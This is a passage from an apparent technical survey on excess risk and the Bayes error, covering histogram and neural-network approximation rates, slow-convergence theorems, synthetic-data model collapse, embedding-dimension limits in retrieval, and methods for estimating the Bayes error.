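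Grünwald and Langford show that when the best classifier has an error rate of 20%, choosing the classifier with the most weight can give an error rate of almost 36%. The same is true of minimum description length, which chooses the classifier that allows the shortest encoding of the labels. They prove that full Bayesian prediction, which averages over all the classifiers, can have an error rate of almost 26%, and they suspect that its error rate can be as high as that of the other two methods.

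The earlier version explains that this failure does not occur if the classifiers have a finite VC dimension, or if every mixture of distributions in the model also belongs to the model. In either case, the weight settles on the closest distribution. The gap shrinks if the prior weights decline faster along the list. Grünwald and Langford concede that Bayesians have mostly used this method of turning classifiers into distributions for classifiers with numerical outputs, not for yes-or-no rules like those in the example.

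A heavier penalty on classifiers with low prior weight solves the problem. Grünwald and Langford consider a method that minimises the error rate on the sample plus √((ln(1/P) + ln n)/(2n)), where P is the classifier's prior weight. In the example, this penalty approaches 0.46 for the flawless classifier and zero for classifier 0, whose sample error rate is 0.20, so the method chooses classifier 0. Grünwald and Langford show that the method's error rate converges to the lowest in the class for every population. Several statisticians have instead proposed raising the probability of the data to a power below one during updating, so that a classifier's lucky record on the sample counts for less.

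### Model classes that grow with the sample

Approximation error sets a permanent floor only if the model class stays fixed. Many methods use a richer class when they have more training cases. The simplest is histogram regression, which divides the range of X into bins and predicts, for each bin, the average outcome of the training cases in it.

Suppose that X is uniform on [0, 1] and that Y = X plus noise with mean zero and variance σ². With k bins of equal width, the best constant prediction in each bin is the value at its midpoint. The remaining squared error is the variance of X within a bin of width 1/k, so the approximation error is 1/(12k²). Each bin contains about n/k training cases, and the average of their outcomes has a variance of about σ²/(n/k), so the estimation error is about σ²k/n. The excess risk is therefore approximately

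1/(12k²) + σ²k/n.

Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives k = (n/(6σ²))^(1/3). At this k, the estimation error is twice the approximation error, and the excess risk is 1/(4k²), which falls in proportion to n^(−2/3). With σ² = 1/6, the best number of bins is simply the cube root of n:

| Training cases | Excess risk, 10 bins | Excess risk, 100 bins | Excess risk, best number of bins |
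|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00250 | 0.01668 | 0.00250 (10 bins) |
| 10,000 | 0.00100 | 0.00168 | 0.00054 (22 bins) |
| 100,000 | 0.00085 | 0.00018 | 0.00012 (46 bins) |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00084 | 0.00003 | 0.00003 (100 bins) |

With 10 bins, the excess risk hardly falls after 100,000 cases, because almost all of it is approximation error. With a million cases, changing from 10 bins to 100 would reduce the excess risk by a factor of more than 30. An analyst who kept the 10 bins that were best for the first thousand cases might wrongly conclude that the data could not support better predictions.

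Flexibility increases error when a simpler class would have been right. A straight line fits this relationship exactly, and its excess risk is about 2σ²/n. The best histogram's excess risk is 7.5 times as large with 1,000 cases and 75 times as large with a million.

Analysts usually do not know σ² or the shape of the curve, so they try several numbers of bins and compare the results on held-out data. The choice can greatly affect the error. Györfi fitted histograms to 200 simulated points from a curve made of four polynomial pieces. The average squared distance from the true curve was 0.004 with bins of width 0.1. It rose to 0.013 with bins of width 0.5, which were too wide to follow the curve, and to 0.062 with bins of width 0.03, which followed the noise.

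The number of features also strongly affects how fast the excess risk falls. Györfi shows that it falls at least as fast as n^(−2/(d+2)), where d is the number of features, if the true function's slope, the features and the noise variance are all bounded and the bins are cubes of a suitable size. With one feature, this is the n^(−2/3) rate of the example, at which halving the excess risk takes 2.8 times as many cases. At the rates for 10 and 20 features, it takes 64 and 2,048 times as many.

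### Universal approximation and Barron's rate

Neural networks offer another way to enlarge the class. A network with one hidden layer of m nodes computes a sum

c + α₁s(w₁·x + t₁) + … + αₘs(wₘ·x + tₘ),

where s is a function that goes from 0 to 1, and training adjusts all the other numbers. Two nodes are enough to represent the XOR function, which no linear threshold rule can do. If s(z) is 1 for positive z and 0 otherwise, then s(A + B − 0.5) − s(A + B − 1.5) is 1 when the bits A and B differ and 0 when they match.

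Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved that a network with one hidden layer of continuous sigmoidal nodes can approximate any continuous function on the unit cube to any accuracy at every point, if there is no limit on the number of nodes or the size of the weights. A classifier's output jumps at the boundary between two classes, so a continuous network cannot match it everywhere, but Cybenko showed that the region where they differ can be made arbitrarily small.

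This property, known as universal approximation, means that adding nodes can bring the approximation error for squared loss as close to zero as one likes, at least when the Bayes predictor is continuous and the features are bounded. The proof is by contradiction and does not show how many nodes a given function needs or how to find their weights. A network of fixed size is still a fixed class with an error floor, which is why formulas for the loss of language models include a term for model size. For the same reason, experimenters can test how much a search system loses by describing each document with a fixed number of coordinates.

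Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, worked out how quickly the error can fall. The result applies to functions for which the number

C = ∫ |ω| |F(ω)| dω

is finite, where F is the function's Fourier transform. The transform writes the function as a combination of waves with frequencies ω, so C is large when the function contains strong high-frequency waves. If the features lie within a ball of radius r, some network with m nodes has an average squared error of at most (2rC)²/m.

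The proof uses the fact that a function with finite C is an average over infinitely many possible nodes. If m nodes are drawn at random from the right distribution, the expected squared error of their average is proportional to 1/m, as it is for the mean of a random sample. At least one set of m nodes must have an error no larger than this expected value, so a network at least this accurate exists.

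The exponent of m in this bound does not depend on the number of features d. Barron compares networks with methods such as polynomial regression, which use m terms fixed in advance and learn only the coefficients. For the same functions, no such method can guarantee an error that falls faster than m^(−2/d). With 20 features, halving the error can require 1,024 times as many terms, whereas doubling the number of nodes halves Barron's bound.

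The number of features, d, can still matter because C may grow exponentially with it. Barron lists many functions for which C grows only in proportion to d or its square root, but a finite C alone does not guarantee that a network of practical size will suffice. Barron also did not know of an algorithm that could provably find good weights in a reasonable time.

With n training cases, the network's estimation error adds a term of order (md/n) log n to the bound. Barron balances this term against the approximation error by letting m grow roughly with the square root of n, which gives a total of order C√((d/n) log n). Apart from the logarithm, halving the bound takes four times as many cases for any number of features, as long as C stays the same. This rate is better than the histogram's because Barron makes a stronger assumption about the function.

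### Consistency without a guaranteed rate

Universal approximation concerns only what the functions in a class can express. Stone's theorem about the nearest-neighbour method also covers what a method learns from a sample, and it extends to other methods that average the outcomes of nearby training cases, such as histograms. Györfi gives two conditions for histograms. As n grows, the bins must shrink to zero width, and the number of bins in any bounded region must become small compared with n, so that most predictions average over many cases. The risk then approaches the Bayes error for every population in which Y² has a finite average, even if the true function is discontinuous.

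Stone's theorem assumes that the training cases are independent draws from the population of interest and that the number of features is finite. With infinitely many features, there are populations for which the error of nearest-neighbour methods does not converge to the Bayes error.

In this sense, a method can avoid both approximation and estimation error in the limit without any knowledge of the relationship between X and Y. But the theorem does not specify how many cases this takes, and Devroye (1982), in *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error*, proved that no general answer exists. For any learning method, any Bayes error R* strictly between 0 and ½, and any sequence of positive numbers a₁, a₂, a₃, … that shrinks to zero, however slowly, there is a population with Bayes error R* on which the method's error rate exceeds R* + aₙ for infinitely many sample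 sizes n.

A simple population shows how convergence can be so slow. Let X be a whole number, and let the probability that X is greater than t be 1/(1 + log₁₀(t + 1)). A coin flip fixed each number's label, Y, in advance. Because X determines Y, the Bayes error is 0, and the error rate of a lookup table that records the label of every number in the training data converges to 0. However, n cases contain at most n different numbers. Even if these were the n most common numbers, the probability that a new case had an unseen number would be about 1/(1 + log₁₀ n), and any method is wrong on half of unseen numbers on average. Its expected error rate is therefore at least 7% after a million cases and 3.8% after a trillion. Reducing it to 1% would take at least 10⁴⁹ cases. If the probabilities declined more slowly, convergence would be even slower.

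Devroye's slow-rate theorem is stronger than the "no free lunch" theorem of Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, in which the bad population can differ for each sample size. As Devroye and Lugosi (1995) point out, the slow-rate theorem keeps the same population for all n, so it describes a single learning curve that falls arbitrarily slowly. It does not show that slow learning is typical. Antos and Lugosi note that for some classes with infinite VC dimension, the error can fall exponentially fast for every population whose labels follow a function in the class. Any guaranteed rate requires assumptions about the population, such as the bounded slope in Györfi's result or the finite C in Barron's.

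Therefore, even if a method is consistent, an analyst cannot conclude that its error rate on a million cases is near the Bayes error. A flat learning curve is not enough evidence either, because the curve may still be falling too slowly to notice, like that of the lookup table between a million and a trillion cases. To tell whether the curve has reached the Bayes error, the analyst needs other information about the population.

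### Training data from the wrong population

If a fixed share of the training cases comes from the wrong population, the excess risk can have a floor even when the model class contains the Bayes predictor and the sample grows without limit.

In *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, Li and Zou (2026) analyse training sets that mix real cases with synthetic ones, which have the same distribution of features but labels from a flawed model. Both kinds of label follow a linear rule plus noise, with coefficients w₁ for the real cases and w₂ for the synthetic ones. If a share p of the cases is synthetic and the training procedure goes through all the cases in random order, the fitted coefficients approach w₁ + p(w₂ − w₁). The excess risk on real cases then approaches a floor proportional to p² times the mean squared difference between the two rules' predictions.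 Dohmatob and colleagues found such a floor in 2024 for other ways of fitting a linear model and named it strong model collapse.

A linear model has a single feature with mean 0 and variance 1. The true slope is 1, and the slope in the synthetic data is 1.2. If half the cases are synthetic, the fitted slope converges to 1.1 and the excess squared error converges to 0.1² = 0.01. A line with slope 1 belongs to the model class, so the approximation error is zero. The Bayes error is the variance of the noise in the real labels, which the synthetic data do not affect.

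The synthetic cases can still help when real ones are scarce. If the noise variance is 1, adding 20 synthetic cases to 20 real ones lowers the expected excess risk from about 0.05 to about 0.04, because the larger sample reduces the estimation error. But adding 1,000 synthetic cases to 1,000 real ones raises it from 0.001 to about 0.0105.

The floor comes from errors in the synthetic labels that all push the coefficients in the same direction, like the doctors' missed diagnoses in the earlier example. Random errors in the labels would average out.

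A larger model can make the problem worse. Suppose there is a second, independent feature with variance 1, whose coefficient is 0.1 in the real data and 0.5 in the synthetic data. If half the cases are synthetic, a model that uses this feature learns a coefficient of 0.3, which adds 0.04 to the squared error. Leaving the feature out would add only 0.01. Li and Zou find a similar trade-off in a model of variable size. As the number of coefficients grows, the approximation error falls, but the part of the floor that comes from the synthetic labels rises toward its maximum.

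Li and Zou show that the floor disappears if the procedure trains on all the synthetic cases first and the real ones afterwards, even if the synthetic share stays the same. The synthetic cases then determine only the starting point for the second stage, and the influence of that starting point fades as real cases accumulate. With a limited number of real cases, this order beats training on the real cases alone whenever the starting point from the synthetic stage leaves less of the initial error after the real-data stage than the original starting point would.

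## Experiments in which the best possible error is known in advance

Experimenters who generate their own data know the population exactly, so they can calculate the Bayes error and subtract it from a model's error to get the excess risk. They can also isolate one part of the excess risk by building tasks with no Bayes error or by letting a model train on the test cases. These experiments can show that a method reaches the Bayes error, or that it fails for a particular reason, but they cannot measure the Bayes error of a real data set, because its population is not known exactly.

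### Artificial images with a chosen Bayes error

Theisen and colleagues made their artificial images in 2021 with a normalizing flow, an invertible neural network that turns random Gaussian vectors into images. Each class has a Gaussian distribution with its own mean, and all classes share one covariance matrix. Training adjusts the network, the means and the covariance matrix to make the real images of each class as probable as possible. To produce an artificial image of a shoe, one draws a vector from the Gaussian for shoes and passes it through the network.

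Because the network is invertible, the images have the same Bayes error as the Gaussian vectors. For two equally common classes, this error is Q(Δ/2). There is no simple formula for ten classes, but because the classes share a covariance matrix, the region where each class is most probable has flat boundaries. A numerical method can integrate over such regions even in hundreds of dimensions. On a two-class problem with 784 dimensions, its results agreed closely with the formula.

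A single setting, the temperature τ, controls the difficulty. It multiplies every standard deviation of the Gaussians without changing their means, which divides Δ by τ. If two classes have Δ = 4 at τ = 1, their Bayes error is 0.003% at τ = 0.5, 2.3% at τ = 1 and 15.9% at τ = 2.

Theisen and colleagues generated artificial versions of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. At each temperature they trained a classifier on 60,000 images and tested it on 10,000, as in the original data sets. On the digits, the error of a standard convolutional network was close to the Bayes error at temperatures below 1 but clearly higher at temperatures above 1.5. For the clothing pictures they used a Wide-ResNet, which was nearly the best classifier of its time on the real Fashion-MNIST. Its error was close to the Bayes error at temperatures below 0.5 and clearly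 higher at temperatures above 1.

At τ = 1, where the artificial clothing images have a Bayes error of 3.4%, Theisen and colleagues also trained a linear classifier, a network with one hidden layer, and AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Newer designs made fewer errors, but even the Wide-ResNet's error was well above 3.4%. The remaining gap could be any mixture of approximation, estimation and optimisation error. Running the flow backwards and applying a linear rule would give the Bayes predictor, but a Wide-ResNet may be unable to express that function, or may need more than 60,000 images to learn it. They left the effect of training set size to future work.

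They also used each flow's Bayes error at τ = 1 to estimate the Bayes error of the real data set that the flow had learned from. The table shows five of their eleven data sets. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes, and EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits.

| Data set | Estimated Bayes error | Lowest error of any classifier they list |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01% | 0.16% |
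| CIFAR-10 | 2.46% | 0.30% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3.36% | 3.09% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.59% | 3.92% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 16.4% | 24.0% |

On six of the eleven datasets, a classifier had already achieved a lower error rate than the estimate. For Fashion-MNIST, chance could explain the difference, because the Bayes predictor's error rate on 10,000 test images would have a standard deviation of 0.18 percentage points. For CIFAR-10, the difference is about 14 standard deviations, so the flow's classes must overlap more than the real ones do. Theisen and colleagues suspect that the flow had too few photographs to learn from. They acknowledge that there is no obvious way to tell how far such an estimate is from the true value for real images, since the calculation is exact only for the artificial ones.

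### Random walks with a known entropy

For a model that predicts the next word of a text, the Bayes error is the conditional entropy of the text, which nobody knows. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) replaced text with sequences whose entropy can be calculated from how they are constructed. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on random walks over graphs. A graph is a set of nodes, some of which are joined by edges. At each step the walk moves from its current node to a random neighbour, and the model must predict which one.

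The best predictor gives the same probability to every neighbour of the current node v. If v has deg(v) neighbours, the expected loss is ln deg(v). A long walk visits nodes in proportion to their number of neighbours, so with M edges in total the Bayes error is

R* = Σ (deg(v)/2M) ln deg(v),

where the sum runs over all nodes. The main graph had 8,192 nodes and 53,292 edges, placed at random. An average node has 13 neighbours, and the Bayes error is about 2.60 nats, which is the uncertainty of a choice among 13.5 equally likely nodes.

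For comparison, Barkeshli and colleagues calculated how fast this floor is approached by a simple learner that counts how often each node follows each other node. A node with deg(v) neighbours has deg(v) − 1 free probabilities, and estimating them from m visits adds about (deg(v) − 1)/(2m) nats to the loss per prediction. The excess loss averaged over a walk of D steps is about (2M − V)/(2D) on a graph with V nodes and M edges. On the main graph, this is 0.05 nats after a million steps and 0.0005 after 100 million.

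The transformers had two layers and saw each sequence once. For each model size, Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the curve L = E + B/D^β to the loss, where E is the fitted floor. For each amount of data, they fitted a similar curve in the number of parameters, with exponent α. The table gives the average exponents.

| Graph | Nodes | Edges | β (data) | α (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 1,000 | about 5,000 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
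| Random | 8,192 | 53,292 | 0.75 | 1.03 |
| A few nodes with very many neighbours | 8,192 | 49,131 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Random | 50,000 | 2 million | 1.36 | 2.44 |
| Word pairs from web text | 50,257 | 33 million | 0.55 | 0.98 |

On the main graph, power laws fit the data curves with a mean squared error 24 times smaller than that of the best exponential curves. A random graph of this kind contains no power laws, though many theorists had traced the power laws in such curves to power laws in the data, like those in word frequencies.

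The experiments are weaker evidence that a fitted floor equals the true one. Barkeshli and colleagues judged their curves against exponential ones and did not compare the fitted floors with the entropies of the graphs. The word-pair model's entropy can be computed from its table of frequencies, but they estimated it as the lowest fitted floor, 5.40 nats. The same procedure gave 3.18 nats for natural text, where the estimate cannot be checked.

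There are reasons to expect a fitted floor to differ from the entropy. With model size fixed, the curve levels off at the entropy plus the approximation error of models of that size, and with the amount of data fixed, it levels off at the entropy plus some estimation error. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on text generated by other transformers, and got nearly the same results whether the generating model had two layers or four. They suspect that a two-layer model cannot capture the difference between the two kinds of text. If so, a fitted floor would include some of the structure in the four-layer text as well as the entropy.

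Optimisation error can affect the curves too. The random-graph results depended on a careful search over training settings, and Barkeshli and colleagues think that small models often fall short because training fails to find the good weights that exist. The fitted values also changed with the range of data included in the fit, as they did for published results on real language models.

### How many sets of documents vectors can separate

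Search systems offer a cleaner test of approximation error. In many of them, an embedding model turns each document and each query into a vector of d numbers. The system returns the k documents whose vectors have the largest inner products with the query's vector. The dimension d limits which rankings the system can produce, however much data it is trained on.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how large d must be if every set of k documents out of n is the right answer to some query. They assume that all vectors have length 1 and that relevant documents score at least 2γ higher than the others, where γ is called the margin. If N = n!/(k!(n − k)!) is the number of sets, they prove that

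N ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d.

If two queries u and u′ have different answers, some document v belongs only to the answer for u, and some document w only to the answer for u′. Then u·(v − w) ≥ 2γ and u′·(w − v) ≥ 2γ, and adding these gives (u − u′)·(v − w) ≥ 4γ. Since v − w has length at most 2, the two query vectors are at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the N query vectors therefore do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes gives Nγ^d ≤ (1 + γ)^d, which is the theorem.

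With a million documents and a margin of 0.1, d must be at least 12 for k = 2 and at least 425 for k = 100. Web-scale search mostly uses fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest embeddings in research have about 4,096.

The result depends heavily on the margin. If no margin is required, 2k dimensions are enough for any number of documents, which follows from 1985 work by Alon, Frankl and Rödl. For k = 2, each document can have its own number t and the vector (t, t², t³, t⁴). The documents at t = a and t = b then score highest for the query vector whose inner product with a document equals −(t − a)²(t − b)² plus a constant. But if 1,000 documents are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, the gap to the next document can be as small as 10⁻¹², and rounding errors of that size can change the ranking.

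Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, determined how many dimensions are needed for a useful margin. When every set of k documents must be retrievable and the number of documents, n, is much larger than k, the largest possible margin in any number of dimensions is about 1/(2√k). A number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k) is necessary and sufficient for a margin of that order. For a fixed k, the required number of dimensions grows only logarithmically with the number of documents, which helps explain why vectors of about 1,000 numbers work for very large collections.

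This also changes how to read the figure of 425. For k = 100, the largest possible margin is about 0.05, so a margin of 0.1 cannot be reached in any number of dimensions. With a margin of 0.05, the theorem of Weller and colleagues requires at least 335 dimensions.

### Vectors fitted directly to the test answers

Weller and colleagues also ran an experiment in which a lack of training data could not cause failure. They replaced the text of each document and query with a freely adjustable vector, then fitted these vectors by gradient descent to the complete list of right answers for k = 2. Every test query was also a training query, so there was no estimation error. They added documents until the procedure could no longer get every query right.

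This happened at about 10 documents with 4 dimensions, 47 with 12, 120 with 20 and 626 with 45. A cubic curve fitted the results closely. The curve gives limits of 4 million documents for 1,024 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096 when extended far beyond the measurements. Weller and colleagues concluded that even the largest embeddings cannot represent all pairs of documents at the scale of the web.

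However, the experiment did not rule out optimisation error. Weller and colleagues used a loss called InfoNCE, which raises the scores of relevant documents relative to the others. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with this loss and found a similar curve. When they switched to a sigmoid loss, which treats each pair of query and document as a separate yes-or-no prediction, they needed close to 5 dimensions almost regardless of the number of documents. Five is the theoretical minimum if a score of zero has to separate relevant from irrelevant documents for every query. The cubic curve therefore mostly reflects the limits of training with InfoNCE, and it greatly overstates the approximation error. The margins in so few dimensions may still be too small for practical use.

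On other tasks, too few dimensions cause a large approximation error. *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (2026) considers comparisons of the form "A is more similar to B than to C". Random positions on a line satisfy half of such comparisons on average. The paper proves that, for some sets of comparisons, an embedding in D dimensions can satisfy every comparison, but an embedding with less than a certain fraction of D dimensions can satisfy essentially no more than half. This holds for any loss function and training method.

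The paper also shows that good embeddings can be infeasible to find. If a few comparisons are wrong, finding an embedding that satisfies more than 50% of the comparisons by any fixed margin is NP-hard in general, even when some embedding satisfies nearly all of them. The proof assumes the Unique Games Conjecture, under which certain problems are hard to solve even approximately.

### The LIMIT data set

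To test real embedding models, Weller and colleagues built a data set called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing things an invented person likes, and 1,000 queries such as "Who likes apples?" Each query has two right answers. All the answers come from the same 46 people, who form 1,035 pairs, so nearly every pair is the answer to some query. A smaller version contains only the documents for these 46 people.

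The table shows recall, the share of right answers among the documents that a system returns. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

| System | Recall in top 100 of 50,000 | Recall in top 2 of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embedding (4,096 dimensions) | 4.8% | 19.0% |
| Gemini Embedding (3,072 dimensions) | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| GritLM (4,096 dimensions) | 12.9% | 38.4% |
| Promptriever (4,096 dimensions) | 18.9% | 54.3% |
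| GTE-ModernColBERT (many vectors per document) | 54.8% | 83.5% |
| BM25 (keyword matching) | 93.6% | 97.8% |

The task is easy enough that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, answered all 1,000 queries correctly when it read them and all 46 documents at once. BM25, a keyword-matching method, does well because the queries repeat words from the documents. When Weller and colleagues replaced the words in the 46 documents with synonyms, BM25's score fell by 89% and it did worse than most of the embedding models.

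A lack of dimensions cannot explain the low scores on the small version, since freely adjustable vectors solved it with 12 dimensions, even under InfoNCE. Weller and colleagues agree and suspect other weaknesses in the models. When they trained a model with 1,024 dimensions on the test queries, it found 99.8% of the right answers in its top 10. Training instead on similar queries about other things that people like raised this figure only from near zero to 2.8%. The model could represent the right answers, but it did not learn a rule that worked for new queries.

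LIMIT is also unlike ordinary search data. Weller and colleagues measured how much each query's answers overlap with those of all other queries. The average was 28.5 for LIMIT and below 0.6 for each of four existing collections. A low score on LIMIT is therefore weak evidence of how often a system fails on the queries people usually ask.

### Replies based on ordinary search data

Wikum, Mishra and colleagues measured how much of the loss comes from the document vectors in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026). They kept an existing model's document vectors and, for each query, used the known answers to search for the query vector that would best retrieve those answers. Recall was above 95% on nearly all of 20 data sets, including LIMIT, even with a small model that has 768 dimensions. The main exception was a collection of COVID-19 papers in which the typical query has 529 right answers.

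The models' own query vectors did far worse, rarely exceeding 50% recall even after further training. On BRIGHT, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning, a retrained Qwen3 model had 98% recall on its training queries and 25% on new ones. On LIMIT it learned the training queries perfectly but reached only 7% on new ones. A model with many vectors per document reached 99.8%. Wikum and colleagues cite two other groups, led by Archish S and Zihao Wang, who also concluded earlier in 2026 that geometry is not the main difficulty in LIMIT.

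The document vectors therefore cause little approximation error on these benchmarks. A large gap in performance between training queries and new ones usually indicates estimation error, though Wikum and colleagues caution that the gap here is partly due to their training setup. Their ceiling is also generous, because they chose each query vector knowing the answer, and a model that sees only the words of the query may be unable to produce that vector.

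A perfect model can provably exist while common training methods fail to find it. In one task constructed to show this, a query is a list of P keywords that are each present or absent. Every document has a binary code, and each bit of the code that a query points to is the XOR of a hidden subset of the keywords. A small network can compute this exactly. But some methods learn only from approximate averages over the training data, as gradient descent on batches does under certain conditions. These methods need a number of averages that grows exponentially with P to do noticeably better than chance. A method that uses individual examples can instead solve a system of linear equations, and almost always recovers the hidden subsets from 2P examples. The Bayes error and the approximation error are both zero here, and 2P examples are almost always enough, so the difficulty is purely computational.

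Killingback, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval*, varied the dimension directly. They trained 13 models with between 4 million and 1 billion parameters, each with several embedding sizes. For a model with 41 million parameters, tested on web search questions, the loss followed

L = 55.21/d^1.76 + 0.024

almost perfectly. The formula gives 0.148 at 32 dimensions, 0.027 at 256 and 0.024 at 1,024, so nearly all of the benefit comes from the first few hundred dimensions. This loss measures how well a model distinguishes a relevant passage from 256 random ones, which is easier than ranking a whole collection. On tasks unlike the training data the pattern was less regular, and some models got worse with more dimensions.

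The Bayes error does not depend on the model, but the fitted constant fell from 0.128 for the smallest model in the same family to 0.018 for the largest. The constant 0.024 is therefore not the Bayes error. Killingback and colleagues explain that the constant includes the limits of the model as well as ambiguous queries and wrong labels, so they fitted a second formula with a separate term for model size. An analyst who tested only the smallest model could have mistaken its constant of 0.128 for a property of the task.

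### Network width and what a network can learn

The width of a network, its number of hidden nodes, limits it in a similar way. In *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, Nguyen and Barbier (2026) studied a "teacher" network that generates outcomes and a "student" network that learns from them, each with one hidden layer. The teacher's nodes respond to different directions in the input, and their weights in the output decline from the most important node to the least. The training outcomes contain random noise.

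In their main experiment, the teacher has 100 nodes and 200 inputs, and the weight of node i is proportional to 1/i. A student that copied the 10 most important nodes exactly would leave 5.2% of the variance of the noise-free outcome unexplained. With 20 nodes it would leave 2.4%, and with 50 nodes 0.6%. A student with all 100 nodes would have no approximation error.

The amount of data limits how many of these nodes any student can learn. Nguyen and Barbier calculate that node i, with weight vᵢ, is learnable only if

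(n/d) vᵢ² / (Δ + ε)

exceeds a threshold that depends on the type of node. Here n is the number of examples, d the number of inputs, Δ the variance of the noise, and ε the lowest average error that any method can reach with n examples. As n grows, the nodes become learnable one after another, each in a sudden jump. With weights proportional to 1/i, four times as many examples roughly double the number of learnable nodes, until all 100 are within reach.

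The trained students' error accordingly fell as they became wider, up to about the number of learnable nodes, and then rose because the additional nodes fitted noise. With 40,000 examples, a narrower student did better than one as wide as the teacher, even though only the wider one could express the true relationship. At the best width, error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n while there were still nodes to learn, and to 1/n afterwards.

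Nguyen and Barbier call ε the "Bayes-optimal error", but it differs from the Bayes error. It shrinks to zero as n grows, whereas the Bayes error for the noisy outcomes is always Δ. They also call the contribution of the unlearned nodes "irreducible", although more examples reduce it.

Nguyen and Barbier's derivation uses heuristic methods from statistical physics, and simulations agree with it. How far it applies to real data depends on the assumed decline in importance. They cite power laws in natural images and word frequencies as motivation, but concede that these do not measure the importance of what a network has to learn. They also concede that their model ignores interactions between the nodes.

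## Estimates of the Bayes error on real classification data

For two classes, the Bayes error is the average of min(η, 1 − η), where η is the probability of a positive outcome for a given input. Real data sets usually record only one label for each input, which is not enough to determine η. The label "cat" on a photograph, for example, is consistent with both η = 1 and η = 0.6.

The test error of the best available classifier is an upper limit on the Bayes error, apart from sampling error and provided that nobody tuned the classifier to the test labels. Test error alone gives no lower limit above zero. To narrow this range, an estimator needs evidence about how often identical or nearly identical inputs have different labels.

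### Nearest neighbours

Thomas Cover and Peter Hart found a simple way to get such evidence in 1967. The nearest-neighbour rule predicts that a new case has the same label as the most similar training case. With unlimited training cases, the neighbour is practically identical to the new case, so their labels are two independent draws with the same η. The draws differ with probability 2η(1 − η). If r = min(η, 1 − η), this equals 2r(1 − r), and the rule's error rate is

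R_NN = E[2r(1 − r)].

Since r is at most ½, 2r(1 − r) is at least r, so R_NN is at least R*. Since the average of r² is at least the square of the average of r, R_NN is also at most 2R*(1 − R*). Solving for R* gives

½(1 − √(1 − 2R_NN)) ≤ R* ≤ R_NN.

If the rule is wrong in 18% of cases, the Bayes error is between 10% and 18%, and both ends are possible. In the XOR example with A and B as features, r is 0.1 for every case, so R_NN is 18% and R* is 10%. If both labels were equally likely in 36% of cases and the label were certain in the rest, R_NN and R* would both be 18%. Voting among more neighbours gives a narrower range.

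The argument assumes that the neighbour is practically identical to the new case. With a limited sample and many features, the two may be quite different, and the rule then makes additional errors that are not part of the Bayes error. In the earlier example of whole numbers with labels fixed in advance by coin flips, the nearest-neighbour rule still has an error rate of at least 7.1% after a million cases. The formula converts 7.1% into a lower limit of 3.7% on the Bayes error, which is actually 0.

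### Distances between the classes

Another approach is to measure how much the classes overlap. For two equally common classes with densities p₀ and p₁,

R* = ½ − ¼ ∫ |p₀(x) − p₁(x)| dx.

This integral is hard to estimate with many features, so statisticians often use measures of overlap that are easier to estimate but only give limits on R*. One is the Bhattacharyya coefficient B = ∫ √(p₀p₁), which is 1 for identical classes and 0 for classes that never overlap. It gives

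½(1 − √(1 − B²)) ≤ R* ≤ B/2.

In the earlier Gaussian example, with class means two standard deviations apart, B is 0.607. The limits are therefore 10.3% and 30.3%, and the true Bayes error is 15.9%.

In 2014, Visar Berisha and colleagues proposed bounding the Bayes error with the Henze–Penrose divergence, which one can estimate without estimating densities. The method connects all the cases in a tree of the shortest possible total length and counts the links between cases of different classes. As the sample grows, the share of such links approaches E[2η(1 − η)], which is also the limit of the nearest-neighbour error rate. The two methods therefore give the same bounds with unlimited data, 12.9% and 22.5% in the Gaussian example.

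Ushio and colleagues point out that methods of this kind can have a large bias because they estimate bounds on the Bayes error rather than its value. In 2019, Noshad and colleagues designed an estimator that converges to the exact value, but the user must know positive lower and upper bounds on both class densities, and nobody knows these for photographs. The normalizing-flow method of Theisen and colleagues doesn't need these bounds, but its estimate for CIFAR-10 was far above the error rate of an existing classifier.

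### Why no estimator has a guaranteed rate

In the worst case, estimating the single number R* is no easier than learning a good classifier. In 1999, András Antos, Luc Devroye and László Györfi proved a counterpart of Devroye's slow-rate theorem. For any method of estimating the Bayes error from labelled cases, and any sequence aₙ that shrinks to zero, there is a population for which the estimate's average distance from R* is at least aₙ for infinitely many sample sizes n.

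Even a large sample can be too small to estimate the Bayes error accurately. Suppose that X is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to a trillion. In one population, a coin flip fixed each number's label in advance, so the Bayes error is 0. In the other, a new coin flip determines the label every time a number occurs, so the Bayes error is ½. A sample can reveal the difference only if some number occurs in it more than once, and a sample of 100,000 cases has a 99.5% chance of containing no repeats. Any estimator that uses a sample of this size must therefore be wrong by about 0.25 or more, on average, for at least one of the two populations.

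Some estimators converge to R* for every population, but without further assumptions nobody can say how large a sample they need. For nearest neighbours, the usual assumption is that η changes little between similar inputs, which an analyst can rarely check on photographs or text.

### Several labels for each item

The problem becomes much easier if someone supplies the probabilities directly. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, proposed an estimator that uses soft labels, the values of η for n items. It is simply their average uncertainty,

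(1/n) Σ min(ηᵢ, 1 − ηᵢ).

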